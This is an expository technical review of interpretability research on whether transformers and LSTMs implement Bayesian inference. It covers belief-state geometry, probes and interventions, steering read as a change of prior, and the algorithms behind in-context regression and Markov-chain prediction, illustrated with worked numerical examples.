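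Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They reduced the LSTM's state to the two to four dimensions in which it varied most, trained a small network to serve as φ, and checked the translated states and their outputs on new episodes. The optimal solutions simulated the LSTMs very well. When the LSTMs simulated the optimal solutions, the translated states often gave inaccurate outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTMs' statistics aren't minimal, so two orderings of the same flips can lead to different states, which training doesn't penalise.

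The counting machine's success in simulating the network adds less to the evidence from matching outputs than it seems to. If a network's predictions match the counting machine's after every possible sequence, each of its states must correspond to exactly one pair of counts, by the argument at the start of this section. The counting machine can then simulate the network, whatever else the network stores. The network's failure to simulate the counting machine could reveal more about the mechanism, but part of that failure may come from the method. To put an optimal state into an LSTM, Mikulik and colleagues set the few main dimensions from φ and fixed all the others at their average values. This discarded up to 12% of the variation in the LSTM's state, some of which may affect its output.

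Similarity between states was also a poor measure on its own. Especially in the bandit tasks, φ often translated the states of untrained networks about as accurately as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a large recurrent network with random weights maps almost every input history to a different state. A flexible φ can then compute the counts from that state. The untrained network also has a sufficient statistic, but it isn't trained to turn that statistic into good outputs.

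### The shape of belief in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from a more specific prediction about internal states. Their main source, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. The source then emits the new state's matching symbol with probability 0.85, and otherwise one of the other two.

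If η is the current belief state, written as a row of three probabilities, the belief state after symbol x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the three numbers, and dividing by that total makes them sum to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, observing an A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A then gives (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B in place of the second A gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

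Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Each symbol maps the set of possible points to a smaller, distorted copy nearer to one corner. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself at every scale.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and looked for this fractal in its residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear probe, here an ordinary linear regression, to estimate the belief state from the 64 numbers in the last layer. The plotted estimates formed the fractal.

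A regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that mean little, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's loss fell. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the input sequences, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

These controls show that the network learned something about belief states, but tests on Mess3 can't show that it learned more than it needs to predict the next symbol. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of the first hidden state. The same formula holds for the other two symbols and states, so anyone with the three next-symbol probabilities can calculate the belief state. A network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have the information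 in the belief state.

Shai and colleagues' second source distinguishes belief states from next-symbol predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Someone who has just seen the first bit of a group should give the next bit even odds, whether the first was 0 or 1. The first bit's value matters only for predicting the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states with the distances between the network's representations of them, and found an R² (the share of variation explained by the fit) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, it was only 0.31. The network's representations evidently contained information that wasn't needed to predict the next symbol.

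The probe failed on each layer individually and worked only when Shai and colleagues gave it all the layers at once. They propose that an optimal transformer must hold everything relevant to the future somewhere in the layers at each position. The ACCA example shows that this isn't true in general, because a later position can attend to earlier ones. An optimal transformer also doesn't have to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that predicts the random-bit source perfectly without doing so. Their result is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce, and it doesn't follow from optimality alone.

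The form can differ in other ways. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other. If the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, so a network can store them separately instead of storing a probability for every combination. With three hidden states per agent and three possible actions for the second, this takes ten numbers instead of 26. The transformers did store the beliefs separately, and a linear probe recovered each with an R² of at least 0.992.

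### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's activations, but the network's later layers may not use it. Suppose a network holds two copies of a belief, and only the first affects its predictions. The probe may read either copy or a mixture of both. The usual test is to change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the network's output changes to match the new belief.

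Sometimes a probe succeeds even though the network has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models until their loss was within about 0.03 bits per symbol of the Bayesian predictor's. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed the state. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and probes given only the last four symbols did as well or better. For these sources, recent symbols carry most of the information about the belief state, and even an untrained transformer passes them along. Training stopped soon after the networks reached the target loss, so longer training might have produced a clearer difference.

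Interventions on the same networks showed that they used information about the hidden state, even though the belief probe could not show that they had learned it. X grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced an activation with the average of a chosen cluster. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, inserting the average of the cluster matched to a state cut the divergence from the correct prediction for that state from 0.79 to 0.32, while inserting the wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.94. When the symbols revealed little about the state, inserting the right cluster's average no longer had a selective effect.

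In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe read belief states accurately from OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, but changing those states had none of the intended effect on the model's output. Replacing the entire activation also failed, so a badly chosen direction can't fully explain the result. The model may have been getting the information from other positions.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where researchers make it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes inserting beliefs about a user's preferences into a model that makes recommendations. The insertion changed the recommendations most in layers 15 to 22 and had no effect in the upper layers, although a probe could still decode the belief there. The model may have already used the belief in earlier layers, so a failed intervention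 in the upper layers doesn't show that the model never used it.

The way researchers fit the probe can also mislead them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network, for which researchers can calculate the correct output for any inserted belief. It reports that probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tend to find directions that produce the wrong output when changed. Such a probe can read the belief accurately from features that are only correlated with it.

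Other interventions have worked well. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a transformer's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way from their original values to the Bayesian predictions for the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its predictions from the belief. The method didn't work for some of the other sources they tried.

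### Belief states in large language models

These small networks were trained only on the source in question. As a step towards ordinary text, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on documents with a hidden variable that had eight possible values. A linear probe could recover a noisy version of the exact posterior over those values.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on sources they had probably never seen. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models, chosen partly because language models can predict such sources well. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the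 exact next-symbol probabilities or their logarithms. For Mess3, they contained no extra information, as expected.

They then replaced the part of the activations that represents the belief with the values for a different belief, at the last ten positions. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief and away from those implied by the real sequence. Inserting a random belief didn't move the predictions towards those implied by the new belief. In separate tests that changed earlier layers, the later layers often restored the original prediction.

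This is good evidence that the models use something the probes find, but what they use may not be the whole belief state. Changing a belief usually changes the next-symbol probabilities it implies, and that alone could explain the effect on the output. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs in ways that left the next-symbol probabilities the same. Later layers still carried traces of the change, but we don't yet know whether it affects predictions further ahead.

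The models also seemed to use less information than the probes could read. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were about as accurate as those of an exact predictor that used only the last 2 to 11 symbols, depending on the source. For most combinations of model and source, a linear readout from the intermediate layers, trained on the correct probabilities, predicted better than the model did. Judging these models' inference only by what a probe can recover would therefore overestimate how well they predict.

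### Steering as a change of prior

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without knowing its exact belief state. In activation steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues made such vectors by averaging a model's activations on prompts that fit a persona, then subtracting the average on contrasting prompts. They propose that steering changes the model's prior for the persona, while examples in the prompt supply evidence.

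The argument depends on the belief having a linear form. Suppose the log odds of a concept are w·v + c, where v is the activation and w and c are fixed. Adding m times a vector d changes the log odds by m(w·d), whatever the prompt was. In Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so a shift that doesn't depend on the prompt can be treated as a change in the prior. Their earlier formula for N examples then becomes

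log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples before the persona becomes more likely than not. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16, and steering that adds 4 lowers it to four. Across their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

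The formula also predicts that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount at every prompt length, as a change of prior would, and it fits the data well. If steering worked like 16 extra examples, it would add 4 to the log odds when the prompt had no examples but only about 0.8 when it had 100, because later examples count for less. A simple preference for answering "yes" can't explain the results either, because the answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half.

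Still, the behaviour doesn't show that the model stores a prior and combines it with a likelihood, because adding a constant to the log odds after the model has weighed the evidence would produce the same answers. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour, considered only two concepts at a time, and found that it stopped fitting when the steering was too strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. Those models may represent the belief non-linearly or not represent the concept at all, or the method may have produced a poor steering vector.

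Concepts can also overlap. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effects of steering a model's beliefs about the emotions in a story varied systematically with the strength of the vector, but steering towards sadness also changed the model's belief about anger. A Bayesian predictor might reasonably connect the two, since sad stories may often contain anger. Researchers would need to know how the model's prior relates the two emotions to tell whether the change in anger reflects such a connection or just an imprecise vector.

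## Different algorithms behind the same optimal predictions

Many procedures could produce internal states that contain everything optimal prediction requires. Transformers, LSTMs and Mamba all matched the Bayesian predictor on the bijection task of Agarwal and colleagues, although they store information about earlier inputs in different ways. Recovering a belief state with a probe also does not show how the network computed it.

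### One regression problem, four methods

Suppose a target y equals βx plus noise with variance 1, and the prior for β is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. There are two examples, x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. The posterior mean of β is

β̂ = Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = (2 + 6)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 8/6 = 4/3

The final 1 in the denominator comes from the prior. At a new input of 3, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 3 × 4/3 = 4. A direct method computes the two sums and divides once.

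A sequential method updates its estimate after each example and tracks the precision, which is 1 divided by the posterior variance. The precision starts at 1 and grows by x² with each example, and the estimate moves by x divided by the new precision, times the prediction error. The first example raises the precision to 2 and the estimate from 0 to 1. The prediction for the second example is then 2, which is 1 too low. This example raises the precision to 6, so the estimate rises by 2/6, to 4/3.

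Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a loss, which here is ½[(2 − β)² + (3 − 2β)² + β²]. The slope of this loss is 6β − 8, so a step of size 0.1 replaces the current estimate β with β − 0.1(6β − 8). The first guess is 0, and each step removes 60% of the remaining error.

Newton's method can replace the division by 6 with multiplications. It starts with a rough value m for 1/6 and repeatedly replaces it with m(2 − 6m). If m starts at 0.1, multiplying each value by 8 gives the estimates in the last row:

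| Method | Successive estimates of β |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.33 |
| Sequential | 1, 1.33 |
| Gradient descent | 0.80, 1.12, 1.25, 1.30, … |
| Newton's method | 0.80, 1.12, 1.30, 1.33, … |

All four methods end at or approach 4/3, so a network's final predictions don't reveal which one it uses. But the methods make different errors if they stop early. At an input of 3, the sequential method predicts 3 after one update, while gradient descent predicts 2.4 after one step. Swapping the order of the two examples changes the sequential method's first estimate from 1 to 1.2 but doesn't affect gradient descent.

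### Gradient descent and Bayesian inference

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can both describe the same network. The Bayesian account specifies the answer, a posterior mean of 4/3, and gradient descent is an algorithm for reaching it. Gradient descent on this loss leads to the posterior mean because the β² term in the loss comes from the prior.

Either claim can be true without the other. The direct method gives the Bayesian answer without gradient descent. A network that takes a single gradient step uses gradient descent but gets 0.80, which is not the posterior mean under this prior. That value is the posterior mean under a narrower prior with variance 0.2, since 8/(5 + 5) = 0.80, so someone who saw only this dataset might mistake the network for a Bayesian predictor with that prior. Other datasets would reveal the difference, because the single step always multiplies Σxy by 0.1,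 while the Bayesian predictor divides it by Σx² + 5.

Requiring more than a point prediction can also rule out some algorithms. A network trained on log loss would need the posterior variance of β, 1/6, to predict how widely the next target might vary. The sequential method already computes the inverse of this variance, the precision of 6, but gradient descent on β alone doesn't.

"Ridge regression" names a function from examples to predictions, not an algorithm, and all four methods in the table compute it.

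### What transformers can compute and what they learn

Two papers from 2022 started much of the research on which algorithm transformers use for regression. One of them, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), first proves that a transformer's weights can be set so that a fixed number of layers performs one gradient step, using a hidden state whose size grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. The weights can also be set to perform one sequential update, using a hidden state that grows with the square of that number. The proofs do not show that training finds these weights.

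They then trained transformers on regression and compared the predictions with those of standard methods. On noisy data, the transformers' predictions were always closest to those of the ridge regression that is Bayes-optimal for the noise and prior used. On noiseless data, where ordinary least squares is optimal, the closest method depended on the network's depth. Networks with eight or more layers predicted like least squares, and those with two to four layers predicted more like ridge regression. Single-layer networks were closest to one step of gradient descent, but the match was not very close.

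The results for intermediate depths are ambiguous. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero, but so does any iterative method that starts at zero and stops early, as the 0.80 in the example shows. A network with too few layers to finish an iterative calculation could therefore look like ridge regression.

Akyürek and colleagues also used probes on a trained network and could read Σxy around layer 7 and the estimated coefficients around layer 12. This order fits a calculation that forms the sum first and then solves for the coefficients. But the direct method and gradient descent both use Σxy and lead to the same coefficients, so finding these quantities doesn't distinguish the two methods. The probes also couldn't show whether later layers used either quantity.

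von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, compared the weights themselves. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. One such layer can perform a gradient step exactly. Starting from β = 0, the prediction after one step is the sum of the targets, each multiplied by the product of its input and the new input, times the step size. For a new input of 3, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 × 3) = 2.4, the same as 0.80 × 3. Attention computes sums of this form.

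The weights of a single layer trained on noiseless regression matched the constructed ones except for a rescaling that doesn't affect the output. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's loss rose just as gradient descent's did. Applying the layer repeatedly, with a smaller step, reduced the loss in the same way as repeated gradient steps.

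This is strong evidence that the layer performs a gradient step, but a single linear layer can do little else. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that one gradient step is an optimal solution for such a layer. The evidence was weaker for von Oswald and colleagues' deeper networks. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and their predictions matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. For five layers, the match required tuning ten extra parameters, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss.

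### Intermediate layers and limits on depth

Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout on each layer of a deeper standard transformer, so that every layer gave its own prediction, and compared these predictions with successive steps of gradient descent and Newton's method. The layers matched Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with the layer's depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

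The regression example shows why the gap is so large. Each iteration of Newton's method doubles the equivalent number of gradient descent steps, so its successive estimates match those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

The difference between gradient descent and Newton's method matters most when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, each gradient descent step with a step size of 0.01 removes only 1% of the error in the flatter direction. Removing 99% of that error takes about 460 steps, compared with nine Newton iterations from the same start. The transformers handled such problems well, which is further evidence that they don't use ordinary gradient descent.

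However, the evidence doesn't establish whether the algorithm is Newton's method. Fu and colleagues note later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. When both methods predict the same intermediate values, these comparisons can't distinguish them. The separately trained readouts may also have done some of the calculation themselves.

A strict limit on depth can make some algorithms implausible, even without comparing intermediate values. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) trained two-layer transformers with linear attention to fit a line through 50 points. His construction for gradient descent needs three layers to run two steps, so these networks probably couldn't run many steps. He showed that they could instead solve the problem directly. Computing the slope requires dividing by the variance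 of the inputs, which layer normalisation can do because it divides a layer's numbers by their standard deviation.

Some of the ten networks Hagiwara trained did use this method. In two of them, the factor that layer normalisation applied had a correlation above 0.9 with the factor the formula requires. In the most accurate network, the correlation was only 0.51, so that network probably used a different method, which Hagiwara has not identified. The networks were trained to output the least-squares answer rather than to predict a new data point, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training on prediction.

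Errors on unusual inputs can also distinguish networks that perform alike in training conditions. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples to force a chosen wrong prediction. They found that alterations that fooled one large transformer often failed on another that differed only in its random initialization.

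### Approximating a likelihood-ratio test

Researchers can make the same comparison for classification by using a task whose optimal statistic is known. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) gave two-layer transformers labelled points from two random sources and had them predict which source had produced a new point. If the two sources are equally common, the best decision depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the point under one source divided by its probability under the other.

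In one task, the sources had different means. Suppose the means are 4 and 6 and both variances are 1. The log likelihood ratio for a point x is then 2(x − 5), so a point at 5.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to come from the second source. In the other task, both means were zero but the variances differed. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the wider source is more likely whenever x is more than 1.36 from zero. A network therefore has to use the point's position in the first task and its distance from zero in the second.

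On the variance task, the transformer was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an oracle that used the exact ratio. Its outputs ranked the points almost exactly as the true ratio did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but their ordinary correlation with the log ratio was 0.60. On the means task, it scored 78.3% against the oracle's 84.6%. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because the oracle was given the true means and variances, which a Bayesian predictor would have to infer from the examples. When the means shifted much more than in training, the correlation with the true log ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the network had learned an approximation suited to its training range.

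They also looked for differences in the computation by passing intermediate states through the network's final output layer. On the means task, they could partly read the decision early, but on the variance task they couldn't read it until the last layer. They suggest that attention heads contribute directly to the decision on the means task, while the variance task takes two stages, perhaps because the network must first compute squared distances. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the activations.

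### Four strategies for predicting Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did make such changes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues had expected this kind of task to need more than two reference predictors, and Gibson and colleagues used four:

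| Predictor | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Uses those frequencies, whatever the current state |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows each other state | Uses the frequencies of states that followed the current one |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Infers which training chain is in use and applies its transition probabilities |
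| 2-Mem | How often each state follows each other state | Infers which training chain is in use and applies its transition probabilities |

The generalising predictors add 1 to each count. With only two states and the sequence ABABABA, 1-Gen gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 0.44. The three earlier As were all followed by B, so 2-Gen gives it (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.80. All four predictors apply Bayes' rule, but those that use only the frequencies of single states discard information. The optimal predictor is 2-Mem for the training chains and 2-Gen for new ones.

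Every network began by predicting like 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, it moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen, and many of these networks later moved to 2-Mem. Other researchers had found the same transient generalisation in regression. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains a network would never memorise, although this is an extrapolation and another method gave about 5,000.

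Near the lower threshold, the outcome depended on chance. When they trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random starts, some soon reached 2-Gen, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps. They propose that parts of the network compete, and the part that predicts better early on receives most of the further training. To test this, they slowed the learning of the 2-Gen mechanism without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network a label for the chain in use raised the threshold tenfold.

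To find the mechanisms, they replaced the information on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each strategy. For 2-Gen, the circuit was an induction head. The first attention layer copies into each position the state that came before it. The second finds the positions where that copied state matches the current one, and averages the states at those positions. In ABABABA, the second layer would find the three Bs that followed an A.

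The 2-Mem circuit averages over the whole sequence instead of doing such matching. Its first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a list of numbers, and its second attention layer averages these lists into a task vector, which indicates the chain in use. A final feed-forward block combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction. Gibson and colleagues showed that the network used the task vector by replacing it with one from another chain's sequence, which made the network predict according to the other chain's transition probabilities.

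So far, each circuit has corresponded to a different predictor. But Gibson and colleagues also built a small network that could only average pairs and could not form an induction head. With enough training chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers (one for each possible transition), it too approached the optimal predictions of 2-Gen. A full transformer could do the same when they forced its second attention layer to average.

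An intervention could tell these two mechanisms apart even if their predictions were identical. Suppose a researcher records the second attention layer's output on a sequence that ends in B, then inserts it while the network processes a sequence that ends in A and comes from a different chain. A network that averages pairs should then predict what follows A in the first chain, because it still combines the inserted output with the current state, A. A network with an induction head should predict what follows B in the first chain, because the inserted output already contains the result of the search for B.

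## Departures from optimal inference as evidence about mechanism

Mechanisms that agree when they reach the optimum often err differently when they miss it, so a network's errors can help us tell which mechanism it uses. We can measure these errors without access to the network's activations. Similarly, if a cash register always prints the right total, we can't tell from the totals whether it works in decimal or binary. But if it drops a carry, the total is short by a power of ten in a decimal register and a power of two in a binary one. Ku and colleagues also recommend studying where a language model deviates from a Bayesian model, because the deviations identify behaviour that needs explaining at the algorithmic level.

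### Ten heads, then ten tails

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + a)/(flips + a + b), which does not depend on the order of the flips. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), gives 11/22, or 0.50. Beta(3,1), which favours coins that tend to land heads, gives 13/24, or 0.54.

If a predictor with the uniform prior multiplies its running totals by 0.9 at each flip, as in the rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to language models, ten heads add up to 6.51. After ten tails follow, the heads total has shrunk to 2.27 and the tails total is 6.51. The predicted probability of heads is then (2.27 + 1)/(8.78 + 2), or about 0.30. If the tails come first, it is about 0.70.

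Psychologists explain similar order effects in people with rules that average each new item into a running belief, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes.

But order also matters to the exact Bayesian predictor for the dealer who swaps between an 80% coin and a 20% coin with probability 0.1 before each flip:

| Predictor | Ten heads, ten tails | Ten tails, ten heads | Ten heads, three tails |
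|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Beta(3,1) prior | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Uniform prior, fading evidence | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Dealer who swaps coins | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The predictors for fading evidence and for the dealer give nearly the same prediction after ten tails but very different ones after three, so an experimenter who tested only the ten-tail sequence could easily confuse them.

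### Five sources of a departure

A network's prediction may differ from the Bayesian one because its prior or likelihood differs from that of the source the experimenter used, because it updates only approximately or lacks a representation it needs, or because its output does not accurately reflect its belief.

One way to test for a model's prior is to give it data that favour no answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. (A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet.) A random string favours no shift, so a model with a uniform prior should give all 26 the same probability, but none of the models did. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because the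 traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. It may instead prefer to write certain numbers, which relabelling the answers would reveal. Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior they recover summarises the model's behaviour and is not something stored inside the model. The summary can still show differences that are lost in a single score. On a test of social stereotypes, Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but it usually chose "unknown" on the questions about religion and seldom did on those about disability.

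Another test is to change the prior while holding the evidence fixed. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes giving a model the same patient record with a stated prior risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. If the record favours a complication with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, the answers for stated risks of 10%, 50% and 90% should be 31%, 80% and 97%. A model that ignored the stated risk would give the same answer every time, and one that ignored the record would repeat the stated risk.

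It is harder to separate a wrong likelihood from approximate updating. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares correct updating from a different prior with several distorted rules, including one due to the economist David Grether:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. A wrong prior shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the evidence, while a wrong β changes how far each piece of evidence moves them. If the coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, each head should add 2 bits to the log odds of the 80% coin. With β = 0.5, it adds 1 bit. But a perfect Bayesian who wrongly believed the two coins land heads 67% and 33% of the time would also add 1 bit per head. A long run of heads distinguishes the two predictors, because the first one's forecast approaches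 0.80 and the second one's approaches 0.67. The experimenter could also state which coin is in use and ask for a forecast of the next flip, which tests the likelihood alone.

Updates can also be too large. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a language model gave roughly twice as much weight to contrary advice as an ideal Bayesian observer would. The researchers hid the model's earlier answer in some conditions, because seeing it raised the model's confidence and would have confounded the comparison.

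A network has a missing representation when it never computes some quantity that the optimal prediction depends on. The test is to change how the input encodes the information without changing the information itself, which would leave an exact Bayesian predictor's forecasts the same.

Finally, the network may hold the right belief but report it inaccurately. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which fits rival rules to people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy, includes a rule under which a report changes only when the belief has moved by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a predictor that starts from the uniform prior and reports 0.50 after ten heads and ten tails would still report 0.50 after two more heads. A third would raise the report to 0.56. The general test for this kind of error is to measure the belief another way, for example by comparing a model's stated answer with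 its next-token probabilities. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the information a model had, its ability to use that information, and the interpretation of its answers.

### When relabelling the symbols breaks inference

Dalal and colleagues ran experiments that isolate a missing representation. Each sequence shows inputs and outputs of a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds a fixed number c and wraps around after 15. Otherwise it is an arbitrary pairing of inputs with outputs. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ pairings, so a few examples that fit a rotation are strong evidence for one. Any first example fits some rotation. If the second fits the same one, the odds in favor of a rotation become 15 to 1, and after a third they are 210 to 1. The Bayesian predictor is then almost certain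 of the next output, with an entropy of 0.06 bits. If it considered only arbitrary pairings, the entropy would be 3.7 bits.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this when the tokens were integers, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. In a second test, each sequence used new random symbols for the numbers and began with a header that listed the symbols in order. A Bayesian predictor could use the header to predict as well as it could with integers, but the transformer's error was 1.28 bits.

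This error is close to that of a predictor that crossed off used outputs perfectly but never considered rotations, which would average about 1.27 bits if half the test sequences were rotations. The network therefore behaved much like an exact Bayesian predictor that lacked one hypothesis. The training data contained as many rotations as in the version with integers, and only the encoding had changed. Someone who saw only the network's predictions might instead blame a prior that gave rotations no weight.

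Integers were unnecessary, since the error was only 0.009 bits with arbitrary symbols that kept the same meaning in every sequence. Increasing the network's size did not help when the symbols' meanings changed between sequences. The error was still 1.17 bits with 316 million weights, whereas 152 million weights cut it to 0.005 bits with integers. A network of 25 million weights made no progress on the changing symbols in 500,000 training steps.

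To locate the failure, they trained networks on parts of the task. A network that only had to translate a symbol into its number using the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. One that had to translate the symbol, add c and translate back reached 18.6% after 150,000 steps, where chance is 6.25%. The networks apparently have difficulty combining the translation with the arithmetic.

Changing symbols did no harm when the hidden structure required no arithmetic. In an involution, if 3 leads to 9 then 9 leads back to 3, so the network only has to match the current input with an earlier output. In a 3-cycle, it takes three steps to get back to the start. The average entropy errors in bits were:

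| What the network must detect | Integers | Symbols relabelled in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, x + c | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication, cx | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involution or 3-cycle | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Linear rule, ax + b | 1.11 | fails |

Dalal and colleagues attribute the network's failure on ax + b to the depth of arithmetic it requires, since finding a involves division. The evidence for this is weaker, because the network may just be slow to learn the rule. Without a special training schedule, the network made no progress on rotations for 80,000 steps and then suddenly learned them. Dalal and colleagues did not try that schedule or longer training on ax + b.

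Transformers can also learn arithmetic when the symbols change between sequences. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on up to 200 equations from small algebraic systems, including addition that wraps around, with new symbols in every sequence. The networks predicted new equations almost perfectly. To find out how, Todd and colleagues built sets of test sequences, each solvable by only one method. For example, a network can complete dp = p by copying an earlier "dp = p" or by using dc = c to infer that d leaves everything unchanged. Removing the earlier copy leaves only the second method. Accuracy was at least 92% on four of these test sets but only about 60% when the network had to chain equations together. So this network mostly relied on relations between equations and did not need to translate symbols into numbers.

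### The gap for frontier models

Dalal and colleagues also tested five commercial models, all since superseded, on the involution task. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small network trained on the task. Dalal and colleagues describe the gap as about 55-fold but warn that this is only a rough guide, because they had to estimate the models' probabilities from the five most likely tokens or from 20 sampled answers.

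The prompt may matter more than the measurement, because it stated that the function was a bijection but not that half the functions were involutions. After five examples that include two swaps, the evidence favours an involution by about 244 to 1. The posterior probability of an involution is then 0.996 with even prior odds, but 0.20 if a model's prior for involutions is one in a thousand. Some of the gap could therefore be correct updating from a reasonable prior, and stating the true proportions in the prompt would help to show how much.

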